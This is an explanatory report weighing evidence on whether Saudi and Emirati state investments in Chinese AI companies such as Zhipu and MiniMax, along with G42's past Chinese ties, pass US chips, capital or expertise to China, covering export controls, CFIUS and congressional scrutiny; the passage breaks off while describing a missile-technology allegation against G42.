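# Do Gulf investments in Chinese AI startups channel US technology and capital to China?

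## What is the concern, and who is involved?

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy advanced AI chips from American companies, and state-backed investors in both countries hold stakes in Chinese AI companies. The investor and the chip buyer often share an owner or a chairman. Since 2023, members of the US Congress and other critics have argued that these ties give China a way around American restrictions. They fear that Gulf money could replace the American investment that Washington no longer allows in Chinese AI, and that American chips or expertise could reach China through the Gulf. Gulf companies and the Biden and Trump administrations have responded that the risk can be managed through sales of Chinese holdings, pledges, and conditions on chip exports.

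### The Saudi funds and firms

Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made the best-known Saudi investment in Chinese AI through its venture arm, Aramco Ventures. The arm operates the Prosperity7 fund, according to the World Economic Forum's *Aramco Ventures*. In 2024, Prosperity7 took a minority stake in Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. Zawya put the fund's size at $3 billion.

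Aramco belongs almost entirely to the Saudi state. At the end of 2025, the government held 81.48% of the shares directly, according to Saudi Aramco's *Annual Report 2025*. Between 2022 and 2024, it transferred another 16% to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and companies PIF owns.

PIF created Humain, the kingdom's main buyer of American AI chips. Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025) reported that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs PIF, launched Humain in May 2025 and became its chairman. At that point, the Zhipu stake and the chip purchases were linked because the state controlled both Aramco and PIF, and PIF itself held a minority stake in Aramco.

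The link is now more direct because Aramco, the parent of a Zhipu shareholder, owns nearly half of Humain, the company that wants American chips. PIF and Aramco (2025) announced in October 2025 that Aramco would take a significant minority stake in Humain, and the deal closed in November 2026. In *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, Abdel Azim (2026) reports that Aramco now owns 49% and PIF 51%, and that Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets. Yazeed Al-Humied, a PIF deputy governor, spoke of bringing the two owners' "AI portfolio of investments together under HUMAIN". Neither Prosperity7 nor any Chinese company appears in the announcement, so it is unclear whether that phrase includes Aramco's venture holdings.

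PIF also owns Alat, a technology company it set up with $100 billion to invest in semiconductors, AI and electronics. In May 2024 Alat's chief executive, Amit Midha, gave the clearest Saudi assurance of the period. He said US officials had so far asked only that Alat keep its manufacturing and supply chains completely separate, but that if Chinese partnerships became a problem for the United States, "we will divest". The Japan Times (2024), which published the remark, also cited a Bloomberg report that US officials had told the Saudis to choose between Chinese and American technology for their chip industry. Midha's assurance now carries less weight. PIF dismissed him in early 2026 and Alat dropped its plans to invest in chip production, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Saudi’s $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions* (Martin, 2026). The change,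 which resulted from a spending review, leaves Humain as the most important Saudi company for chip exports.

### The Emirati funds and firms

In Abu Dhabi the common link is a person. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, is both the country's national security adviser and Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler. He chairs three bodies that bear on the China question:

- **G42** is an AI company that buys and operates American chips, and US officials have long worried about its links to China. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired its year-end board meeting on 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) still described him as chairman in July 2026.
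- **MGX** invests in AI infrastructure, semiconductors and AI models. G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, were its founding partners, as TRENDS MENA reported. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired its third board meeting of the year in October 2026, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).
- **The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA)** is the emirate's sovereign wealth fund, now in its fiftieth year. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired its first board meeting of 2026, as The National (2026) reported in May.

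Common control matters because an American official who reviews a chip sale has to judge the buyer. ADIA and G42 are legally separate, but the same man chairs both and also advises the state on security. If ADIA holds shares in a Chinese AI developer while G42 applies for Nvidia processors, he could, in principle, weigh one's interests against the other's or pass on what he learns.

A shared chairman is weaker evidence than it may look. ADIA's managing director, Sheikh Hamed bin Zayed, is responsible for investment operations, while the board sets strategy and risk limits, according to ADIA's *Annual Review 2023*. A particular purchase of Chinese shares may therefore never have come before the chairman. G42's board also has American members, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft owns a minority stake in the company. MGX has invested heavily in American AI. It co-led OpenAI's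 $122 billion funding round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). That investment gives Abu Dhabi a large interest in American success, but it also places a shareholder in a leading American laboratory under the same chairman as any Chinese holdings.

### What US law controls

The US government's main tool is the export licence, the Commerce Department's permission to ship a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a given buyer. Commerce can refuse a licence or attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. The controls still apply after delivery, so a company in Riyadh would also need US permission to send a licensed chip on to Shanghai. Officials call it diversion when a licensed item passes to a user or country that the licence does not allow. Remote access is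 harder to police because a customer in another country uses the chips over the internet and the hardware never leaves the data centre.

Commerce also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods or technology without a licence. Commerce usually refuses those licences. The list restricts what suppliers may send to a company but does not stop foreign investors from buying its shares, so a Gulf fund could own part of a Chinese developer on the list without breaking an export rule.

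Another body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), reviews foreign stakes in American companies for security risks and can force a sale. It has no power over a Saudi fund's purchase of shares in Beijing, but if the same fund wants part of a Californian start-up, the fund's Chinese ties can count against it. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected CFIUS to review some of the Gulf's technology investments "even if they ultimately receive approval" (Bartenstein, *Mideast Wealth Funds Draw Greater US Scrutiny Over China Ties*, November 2023).

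A separate restriction, an executive order President Biden signed in August 2023, limits US investment in certain sensitive technologies in China. The order applies to Americans and doesn't cover a Saudi or Emirati fund that invests its own money in a Chinese company, which is why there is concern that Gulf money will replace American capital.

The chip controls, by contrast, do reach the Gulf. They were aimed mainly at China until 2023, when the United States extended them to buyers elsewhere. According to Al-Monitor's *US reportedly slows AI chip exports to Mideast*, the wider restrictions covered some Middle Eastern countries that used both American and Chinese products, though officials did not name the countries at the time. Gulf buyers now needed US approval for the most advanced chips, which gave Washington leverage when it asked them to loosen their ties to China.

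In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that US officials had slowed the issuing of licences for large shipments of AI accelerators to the Middle East. Accelerators are the processors, made by Nvidia, AMD and others, that train and run AI models. The Biden administration was also reviewing the security implications of AI development in the region. News of Prosperity7's investment in Zhipu broke the same week, and Al-Monitor reported the two stories together. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish one, since the security review was already under way and Bloomberg reported delays rather than refusals. American suspicion of Gulf funds also predated the deal. Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu* described the investment as coming amid heightened scrutiny of Middle Eastern wealth funds with close ties to China.

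### The Select Committee's case against investment

The leading critic in Congress has been the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), set up in January 2023 to examine strategic competition with the party. It investigates and makes recommendations but does not grant export licences. *The CCP's Investors*, its February 2024 report on American firms, contains its fullest argument about why money matters, which later critics could readily extend to the Gulf.

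The Committee examined five US venture capital firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International. It found that they had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies that worked with the military, facilitated human rights abuses or strengthened China's semiconductor supply chain. More than $1.9 billion of this went to AI companies, over half of it to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. More than $1 billion went to over 150 semiconductor companies. The Committee drew on information from the firms and interviews with senior executives. It considered the totals an undercount because it had looked at only five investors and a subset of their deals.

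The Committee argued that American policy was inconsistent. The United States bars exports of sensitive technology to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, but at the time it let American investors fund "the next SMIC". The Committee therefore asked Congress to prohibit investment in companies on US blacklists, including the Entity List, and to restrict investment across whole sectors.

The Committee considered expertise as important as cash. It found that venture firms helped Chinese start-ups expand abroad, manage their businesses, hire staff and attract other investors. The most concrete example is Lip-Bu Tan, Walden's founder and a former chief executive of the American chip-design software company Cadence. Tan sat on the boards of SMIC and of AMEC, another Chinese semiconductor company. He said he had advised AMEC on strategy and team building and introduced it to new shareholders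 and partners.

The point about money applies reasonably well to a Gulf fund, because a dollar from Riyadh pays for the same engineers and servers as a dollar from California. But the $3 billion was invested over some two decades, and the Committee did not estimate how much the companies would have raised without it. It noted that many of them also received Chinese state support, and took this as a sign that American investors were serving Beijing's priorities. That support also suggests that some of these companies could have managed without foreign capital.

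The point about expertise applies less well to sovereign funds. Tan had run a company at the centre of chip design. In its submission to the Committee, Walden distinguished early-stage investors, whose advice start-ups expect, from late-stage funds, which choose companies mainly on past financial performance. A sovereign fund with a small holding in an established company looks more like a late-stage fund. It can offer credibility with other investors, which the Committee also counted as a benefit, but that is different from passing on knowledge of chip design.

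Some of the five firms had sold some of their Chinese investments, but the Committee pointed out that even then the Chinese company "had already benefited from the investment in the first instance". Selling shares, the Gulf's preferred remedy, may reassure Washington about the future, but the Chinese company keeps the money it raised.

### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

The title question contains three claims, and proof of one would not prove the others.

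**One concern is that Gulf money replaces American money.** Testing this requires knowing how much Gulf investors contributed, what share of a company's funding that was, and whether someone else would have supplied it. The company receives the money only if the investor buys newly issued shares, since buying existing shares pays the shareholder who sells them. Even a large Gulf investment would show little replacement if Chinese investors had been willing to provide the money instead. Al-Monitor reported in 2024 that Chinese AI companies were finding it hard to raise money internationally and had turned to domestic backers such as Alibaba and Tencent.

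**Gulf owners pass on American chips or know-how.** The relevant evidence for this claim would be shipping and customs records, logs of who used a data centre, transfers of staff or files, and breaches of licence conditions. A list of shareholdings cannot settle the matter, because an equity stake does not by itself move chips. When Prosperity7 invested in Zhipu, it provided money and received shares. For an American processor to reach Zhipu through Saudi Arabia, the US Commerce Department would first have to license a sale to a Saudi buyer such as Humain, the supplier would have to deliver it, and the buyer would then have to ship it onward or let Zhipu use it remotely. The investment accomplishes none of these steps. Common ownership can provide a motive and an introduction, but it is not necessary, since a company with no Chinese shares could also divert chips for profit.

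**A stake in a Chinese startup gives Beijing influence over a Gulf buyer of American chips.** This is the least intuitive of the claims, because Prosperity7 acquired rights in Zhipu, while Zhipu acquired none in Prosperity7 or Humain. Any influence would have to come from what the Gulf investor stands to lose if it displeases the Chinese government, such as the value of its shares or its access to future deals. Evidence for it would be a decision that a Gulf company changed under Chinese pressure, or contract terms that gave a Chinese party a say in such decisions. The stake's effect would be hard to separate from that of other ties between the two sides. China is Aramco's largest customer, and Aramco had revenue of about $416 billion in 2025, while the whole Prosperity7 fund is $3 billion. Beijing could have used oil purchases as leverage over Aramco before the investment in Zhipu, and it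 still could if the stake were sold.

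## How much Gulf money has reached Chinese AI companies, and does it matter?

According to published figures, Gulf state investors have put about $95 million into two leading Chinese AI model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax. They also led a funding round for the Chinese robotics start-up Spirit AI, but the size of their share is not public. Chinese state funds and stock-market investors have invested far more in the same companies.

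### Prosperity7's stake in Zhipu

Zhipu was one of four leading Chinese generative AI start-ups when Prosperity7 invested. At the end of May 2024, the Financial Times' *Saudi Fund Invests In China Effort To Create Rival To OpenAI* reported that the fund had joined a roughly $400 million funding round that valued Zhipu at about $3 billion. Two people familiar with the deal said Prosperity7 was a minority investor in the round. Until then, the four companies had relied on government funds and large Chinese cloud providers. Zhipu's existing shareholders included Alibaba, Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and China's National Social Security Fund.

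A person close to the fund gave a political motive, saying, "The Saudis don't want Silicon Valley dominating this industry." This claim rests on one unnamed source, and an ordinary commercial motive would also fit the facts. Prosperity7 had built a team of about a dozen people in China over four years while other global funds were cutting back there. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had appeared at the fund's investment forum in Beijing that month.

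Neither Prosperity7 nor Zhipu responded to the Financial Times, and Aramco had no immediate comment when Bloomberg called on a non-working day, according to Gulf News. No member of the Select Committee seems to have commented publicly on the deal either, though the Committee had published its report on American venture capital only three months earlier. The case against this investment therefore has to rely on what the Committee wrote about American investors.

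Almost two years later, Arab News' *Middle Eastern funds reap record gains from Chinese AI companies* (2026) put Aramco Ventures' investment before the flotation at around $30 million. This is the best available figure, but it is an estimate because the article doesn't cite a filing. Aramco supplied about 7.5% of the 2024 round if it invested the full amount then, and less if it bought some of the shares at another time.

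At a $3 billion valuation, $30 million buys about 1% of a company. By late 2025 Zhipu's founders and their associates controlled about 33% of the shares under an agreement to vote together, so Prosperity7 was never close to controlling the company. Zhipu used up an average of 194.5 million yuan (about $27 million) of cash a month in 2024, so the $30 million would have lasted about five weeks. It was also roughly 2.6% of the more than 8.36 billion yuan that Zhipu raised in eight private rounds before going public.

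### What the rise in the share price means

By March 24, 2026, Aramco's stake in Zhipu was worth about $415 million, according to Arab News, or nearly 14 times what Aramco paid. Zhipu received Aramco's money only once, when it issued the shares. The later gain belongs to Aramco, so the $415 million doesn't measure Saudi support for Chinese AI.

A high share price can still help a company by letting it sell new shares for more. Zhipu did this in July 2026, when it raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) in a further share sale. But the cash came from the buyers of those shares, who together spent more than 130 times Aramco's original investment.

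There is no report that Aramco has sold its stake, and it probably could not have done so by the summer of 2026. Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026) valued the shares that became tradable in early July at HK$41.3 billion, or HK$1,610 each. That is about 25.7 million shares, which closely matches the number bought by the flotation's cornerstone investors, who agree before a share offering opens to buy a fixed amount and hold it for a set period. Aramco's fund Prosperity7 bought earlier, and Chinese company law generally bars holders of pre-flotation shares from selling for a year after listing. If that rule covers Prosperity7's shares, Aramco could not sell until January 2027.

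### The Entity Listing

The investment became more awkward for Aramco in January 2025, when the Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through advanced AI research. The notice gave no example of a military contract or product, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

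Zhipu said the decision lacked a factual basis and would not significantly affect its business because it had all the core technology it needed, as Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Before listing its shares, the company also claimed that it had not relied on any item covered by US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025, though it had an obvious reason to reassure investors.

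The listing did not require Aramco to sell, but it changed how the stake looked in Washington. From January 2025 Aramco, a Saudi state company, owned part of a business that the US government had formally tied to China's military, though it had been a promising start-up when Prosperity7 backed it in 2024. In October 2025 Aramco also agreed to buy a stake in Humain, which wanted American chips.

### MiniMax, Spirit AI and the larger sums

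Prosperity7 kept investing in Chinese AI after the listing. In March 2025 it led a round of 528 million yuan ($72.8 million) for Spirit AI, a Hangzhou company that makes humanoid robots and the models that control them. All the other investors named in DealStreetAsia's *Aramco's Prosperity7 leads $73m financing in China's Spirit AI* appear to be Chinese, including the venture arm of the state-owned China Merchants Group. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms of a round and often contributes the most money, so Prosperity7 probably mattered more at Spirit AI than it had at Zhipu.

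Abu Dhabi's main investment came in January 2026, when the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) bought $65 million of shares in MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, develops models that generate text, audio, images and video. The IPO raised about $619 million in total, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*.

| Chinese company | Gulf investor | Gulf contribution | Total raised | Gulf share |
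|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2024 round | Prosperity7 | about $30 million | about $400 million | at most 7.5% |
| Spirit AI, March 2025 | Prosperity7 | not public | $72.8 million | unknown |
| MiniMax, January 2026 flotation | ADIA | $65 million | about $619 million | 10.5% |

Even if Prosperity7 had supplied all of Spirit AI's round, the three investments would come to less than $170 million. The five American venture firms the Select Committee examined had put more than $1.9 billion into Chinese AI companies, though over a much longer period. Based on the known deals, Gulf funds have replaced only a small part of what Americans used to invest. Total Gulf investment could be higher, since private rounds often go unannounced. Prosperity7's purchase of Zhipu shares became public only because people familiar with it talked to reporters.

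The answer also depends on what counts as an AI company. In March 2026 a unit of PIF agreed to buy the games company Moonton from ByteDance for $6 billion, Arab News reported. That is more than 35 times the value of the three start-up deals combined. The Select Committee had counted ByteDance as an AI company, and ByteDance could spend the proceeds on AI. But ByteDance gives up a business in return for the money, whereas a company that issues new shares to an investor keeps everything it had.

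Another large sum went from Alat, a Saudi company, to Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker. In late May 2024, only weeks after Amit Midha's pledge to divest, Lenovo announced that it would issue Alat $2 billion of convertible bonds, which are debt that the lender can exchange for shares. In return, Lenovo was to open a regional headquarters in Riyadh and build a factory in Saudi Arabia.

The two events are consistent, since Midha had promised only to leave if asked. But the pledge did little to restrain Saudi investors. Although TIME presented it as a commitment by the country, Midha ran one PIF company and had no authority over Aramco, whose fund was buying into Zhipu at about the same time.

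### Would the companies have found the money elsewhere?

Zhipu's fundraising after the Entity Listing is a partial test of whether Gulf money matters. The listing made the company a much riskier holding for foreign investors that also did business in the United States. Zhipu still raised 3 billion yuan ($418.7 million) in the first seven months of 2025, all of it from state investors linked to Chinese cities, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*. That is about 14 times Aramco's reported stake. Huafa Group, a state-owned conglomerate in Zhuhai, put in 500 million yuan, more than twice as much as Aramco. The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* described Chinese cities as competing to back promising AI start-ups.

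Demand was stronger still when Zhipu went public in January 2026, raising over HK$4.3 billion ($552 million). *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (Lv, 2026) reported that Hong Kong investors oversubscribed their part of the offering 1,159 times and international investors theirs about 15 times. The Hong Kong figure exaggerates real demand, because small investors there often order far more shares than they expect to get. The international figure is a better guide, so Zhipu could probably have lost any single buyer without raising less.

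The same was probably true of MiniMax. It first offered 25.4 million shares, then sold 29.2 million at the top of its price range. The extra shares were worth about $80 million at that price, more than ADIA's whole purchase.

All of this evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, so it is a weaker guide to the spring of 2024, when Chinese AI companies were struggling to raise money abroad and nobody knew that Zhipu's shares would one day trade at HK$1,610. Without Prosperity7, Zhipu might have had to accept a lower valuation or wait longer to close the round. But if the $30 million figure is right, its other backers had already committed more than 90% of the money, and several could easily have covered the rest. It is hard to believe that the company's research would have gone very differently.

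### Credibility and customers

Critics can accept these figures and still object that a startup benefits from having an early foreign backer's name on its shareholder list. American funds had left, and so had global investors such as SoftBank and Tiger Global, which financed an earlier generation of Chinese AI companies. A consultant in Beijing told the Financial Times that Saudi Arabia had become so important "because the US funds aren't here". The first foreign investor to return could reassure others and help the startup find customers in the Gulf, who might pay better than those in China. The Select Committee had made much the same argument about American firms, counting introductions and reputation among the benefits they brought.

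The evidence only modestly supports the point about credibility. Foreign investors did not visibly follow Prosperity7 into Zhipu's private rounds, though the Entity Listing may have kept them away. ADIA's investment in MiniMax is a better example. ADIA supplied nearly a fifth of a cornerstone tranche of about $350 million, and other buyers can see from such an early commitment that a large institution has looked at the company and is willing to hold its shares.

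However, Abu Dhabi's endorsement can't have been MiniMax's only source of credibility abroad. The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* named Alibaba and South Korea's Mirae Asset among the other cornerstone investors. Two of Wall Street's best-known banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, were among the underwriters, which arrange and sell an offering.

The evidence on whether Gulf investment brings customers is mixed. A year after the Saudi investment, Zhipu had almost no Gulf sales of its main product, models installed on clients' own machines. These models earned the company about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. Clients in mainland China accounted for 88.4% of those sales and clients in Malaysia and Singapore for 11.1%, which leaves at most 0.5% for the Gulf.

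MiniMax has done better in Saudi Arabia. In September 2026 Humain released a large language model designed for Arabic and built on MiniMax's open-source M3 model, as Dou reported in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3*. Humain had commissioned the work from MiniMax, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia*, which also reported that Tencent's cloud business had won a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients. Access to the Gulf market clearly benefits Chinese AI companies. But MiniMax's known Gulf shareholder is in Abu Dhabi and its customer is in Riyadh, so the contract doesn't look like a result of that investment. Humain could still buy Chinese models even if the US government forced every Gulf fund to sell its Chinese holdings.

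### What Washington can do about a Gulf fund

American law gives Washington little direct power over these investments. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules, which took effect in January 2025 under President Biden's 2023 order, apply to US persons. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

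The rules therefore apply to a Gulf fund's American employees but not to the fund itself. A US person in a senior role at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct it into a deal that the rules would prohibit for an American company. This could matter to Prosperity7, which has an investment team in the United States. The effect will probably be small, because an American manager can comply by staying out of the decision while colleagues in Riyadh or Beijing make it. The rules also came too late to affect the Zhipu round.

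CFIUS has more leverage, as Prosperity7 learned before it invested in Zhipu. In 2022 the fund was a lead investor in a $25 million round for Rain AI, a Silicon Valley start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman that designs AI chips modelled on the brain. CFIUS reviewed the deal and told Prosperity7 to unwind it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investor.

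CFIUS did not confirm or explain its decision. Bloomberg presented growing American suspicion of Middle Eastern funds with close ties to China as background to the case, but the committee might have objected to any foreign state's stake in a designer of AI chips. Either way, the forced sale protected an American company but did not deter Prosperity7 from investing in China. The fund backed Zhipu about six months after the news broke. A fund that expects CFIUS to keep it out of sensitive American start-ups has less to lose by investing in Chinese ones.

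In February 2025 the Trump administration tried to change that calculation with its America First Investment Policy, which offered investors from allied and partner countries faster CFIUS review of their American deals if they kept their distance from China and other adversaries. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, reaffirmed congressional support for the policy in a March 2026 letter to the Treasury secretary, according to the committee. His letter concerned Chinese investment in American industries, not Gulf investment in China.

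Prosperity7 led Spirit AI's round only weeks after the policy appeared, and ADIA bought its $65 million holding in MiniMax eleven months after it. ADIA manages around $1 trillion, so the quicker approval of large American deals that the policy offers should be worth far more to it than the MiniMax holding. Both funds may have judged that Washington would tolerate small holdings. Arab News reported that some Gulf investors were still looking for Chinese deals while avoiding any that might cause concern in Washington. Others had gone further under American pressure, including G42, which sold its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies.

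## Has US technology reached China through Gulf firms?

There is no public case of an American AI chip reaching China through a Gulf company. The most serious allegation, from unnamed sources, is that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 gave the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei software that extended the range of China's air-to-air missiles. G42 denies this, and the software may not have been American. G42 is still the best test of the wider concern that Gulf firms pass US technology to China, because US intelligence officers and two congressional committees have looked into its Chinese ties and because it promised to cut them.

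### What the Select Committee alleged

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American officials feared G42 could pass advanced US technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2023) noted that the CIA had also written a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. The report's conclusions are not public.

Five weeks later Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, asking her department to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) summarises his claims, some of which have much better support than others.

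The Committee's broadest claim was that Peng "operates and is affiliated with an expansive network" of Emirati and Chinese companies. It said these companies developed dual-use (civilian and military) technology and materially supported China's military and human rights abuses. The Committee cited documents it had reviewed but did not describe them in its summary.

The Wire China, a news outlet, had already found parts of the network in corporate records a few weeks earlier. Peng was executive director of the Beijing subsidiary of Pegasus, a company he ran before G42, and vice-chairman of a 3D-printing firm in Guangzhou in which G42 had invested. G42's chief investment officer ran its two Chinese subsidiaries. He had previously been a senior executive at Yitu, an AI company under US sanctions for allegedly helping China monitor Uyghurs. These records establish business ties but not military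 ones. The Wire China could not determine what Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary did.

The claim about Huawei is the best supported. Pegasus agreed in 2017 to develop smart-city and public-safety technology with Huawei, which later supplied G42's own infrastructure, according to the officials who spoke to the New York Times. G42 in effect admitted this when it promised to stop using Chinese hardware. But buying from Huawei brings Chinese technology to Abu Dhabi, which is the opposite of what the Committee feared. The danger is indirect, because Huawei equipment in the same network as American chips might give Huawei or the Chinese government a way into the American systems.

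G42 also announced a joint Covid testing laboratory with the Chinese genetics company BGI in 2020. The United States sanctioned three BGI units in March 2023. The partnership raises questions about who could see patients' genetic data, but it doesn't show that American technology went to China.

The Committee's last claim was that companies and executives linked to G42 were affiliated with a Chinese scientist formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It alleged that he had stolen millions of dollars of US military-funded research to set up a government laboratory in Beijing, though its summary mentions no court finding against him. It warned that he could also take American technology on G42's behalf, but did not claim that he had.

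The summary contains no example of G42 giving American technology to China. Gallagher asked Commerce to add G42 to the Entity List, which it never did. He didn't need an example to make the request, because Commerce can list a company that it believes poses a significant risk to national security.

### G42's answer

G42 "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex", according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). The company did not deny having Chinese partners, and called such partnerships "standard practice among global technology companies". It also said that since 2022 its strategy had been to align fully with its American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technologies.

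The claim about 2022 is hard to reconcile with G42's later investment in ByteDance. Its investment fund, 42XFund, bought more than $100 million of ByteDance shares in the months before March 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023). The fund bought the shares from existing investors, so ByteDance received none of the money. G42 could argue that a shareholding is not an engagement in advanced technology, but it could not say the same of the Huawei equipment that was still in its systems in late 2023.

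### How G42 cut its ties

American pressure had begun well before Gallagher's letter. In the spring of 2023 Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, that the Emirates would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June US officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42, and he accepted them. The Wall Street Journal reported these details in a July 2026 investigation, which Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* summarised. No audit findings appear to be public.

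In December 2023 G42 announced it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Peng told the Financial Times (Fortune, 2023). Two months later he said all of G42's investments in China were "already divested" and it no longer needed a physical presence there (Bloomberg, *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024). The holdings included the ByteDance shares, according to DailyAI's *Abu Dhabi-based AI firm G42 cuts ties with Chinese firms* (2024). Gallagher said he was glad G42 had reduced its exposure (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024).

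The White House also wanted to check for itself whether G42 was keeping its word. The CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi, where he examined the company's leadership, partnerships and security practices. For more than six months, he told Sheikh Tahnoon what G42 had to change to qualify for American technology. When US intelligence found facts that contradicted Peng's promises, Gannon raised them informally with Peng or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. G42 removed Huawei equipment worth $150 million.

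This is the best available evidence that G42 made real changes, because the United States had someone on site with access to US intelligence. It also shows that some of Peng's early assurances were wrong. Gannon was helping G42 pass a test while reporting on whether it had passed, so his judgement was less independent than an outside audit would have been. Officials in Washington remained divided.

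### Did G42 really divest?

Bloomberg (2024) reported in July that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over management of 42XFund. The fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding Company and is also G42's parent.

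The account relies on people familiar with the matter. Lunate declined to comment, and 42XFund did not respond. The account is hard to reconcile with February reports that G42 had sold its ByteDance shares. One explanation is that G42 gave up the fund, but the fund kept at least some of its Chinese assets. In that case, Peng's statement would be accurate for G42 as a company, but the man who chaired G42 would still have controlled the holdings.

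Whether moving the fund to Lunate counts as divestment depends on what Washington wanted to achieve. The transfer helped if the aim was to keep G42's managers from doing business with Chinese companies, but it did almost nothing to end Sheikh Tahnoon's financial interest in Chinese technology. The exact terms of G42's agreement with the Biden administration are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the transfer broke them. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE*, a 2026 report critical of the Trump family's business with the Emirates, described the move as an apparent attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing. Bloomberg wrote that the transfer raised questions about whether G42 was keeping to the spirit of the deal, but did not report a motive.

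### The Microsoft investment and the request for intelligence

The changes at G42 helped make possible Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also accepted a binding security framework, which they developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*.

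The Biden administration defended the deal on the grounds that it replaced a Chinese supplier with an American one. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). Supporters also argued that the UAE would turn to China if the United States shut it out. This is somewhat plausible, since G42 had built its systems with Huawei before.

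John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, and Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, were less confident. In July 2024 they wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, in a letter reproduced in the committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing*. They accepted that Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology in the first phase of the partnership, but they wanted much stronger safeguards before the second phase, which was to involve exports of sensitive American technology to the UAE.

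The chairmen alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They did not name the entities. They asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to examine G42's links to the Chinese state and the risk that hardware or research would reach China. They wanted the results before G42 received any technology.

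A few days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP warned in *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024) that the partnership "could also open a backdoor for U.S. technology & dollars" to reach China's surveillance state and military research. The Committee was describing a possibility, and it acknowledged in the same passage that the deal could benefit American business. No assessment by the National Intelligence Council appears to be public, though the committees may have received a classified answer.

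### The missile allegation

The allegation about missile technology became public in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on intelligence that US agencies had obtained in 2022. G42 had allegedly provided Huawei with technology that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology reportedly included software to optimise the missiles' flight. According to *India’s close Muslim friend provided China with military technology used by Pakistan*, the newspaper cited six people familiar with the matter, two of whom said the technology had gone to Huawei.

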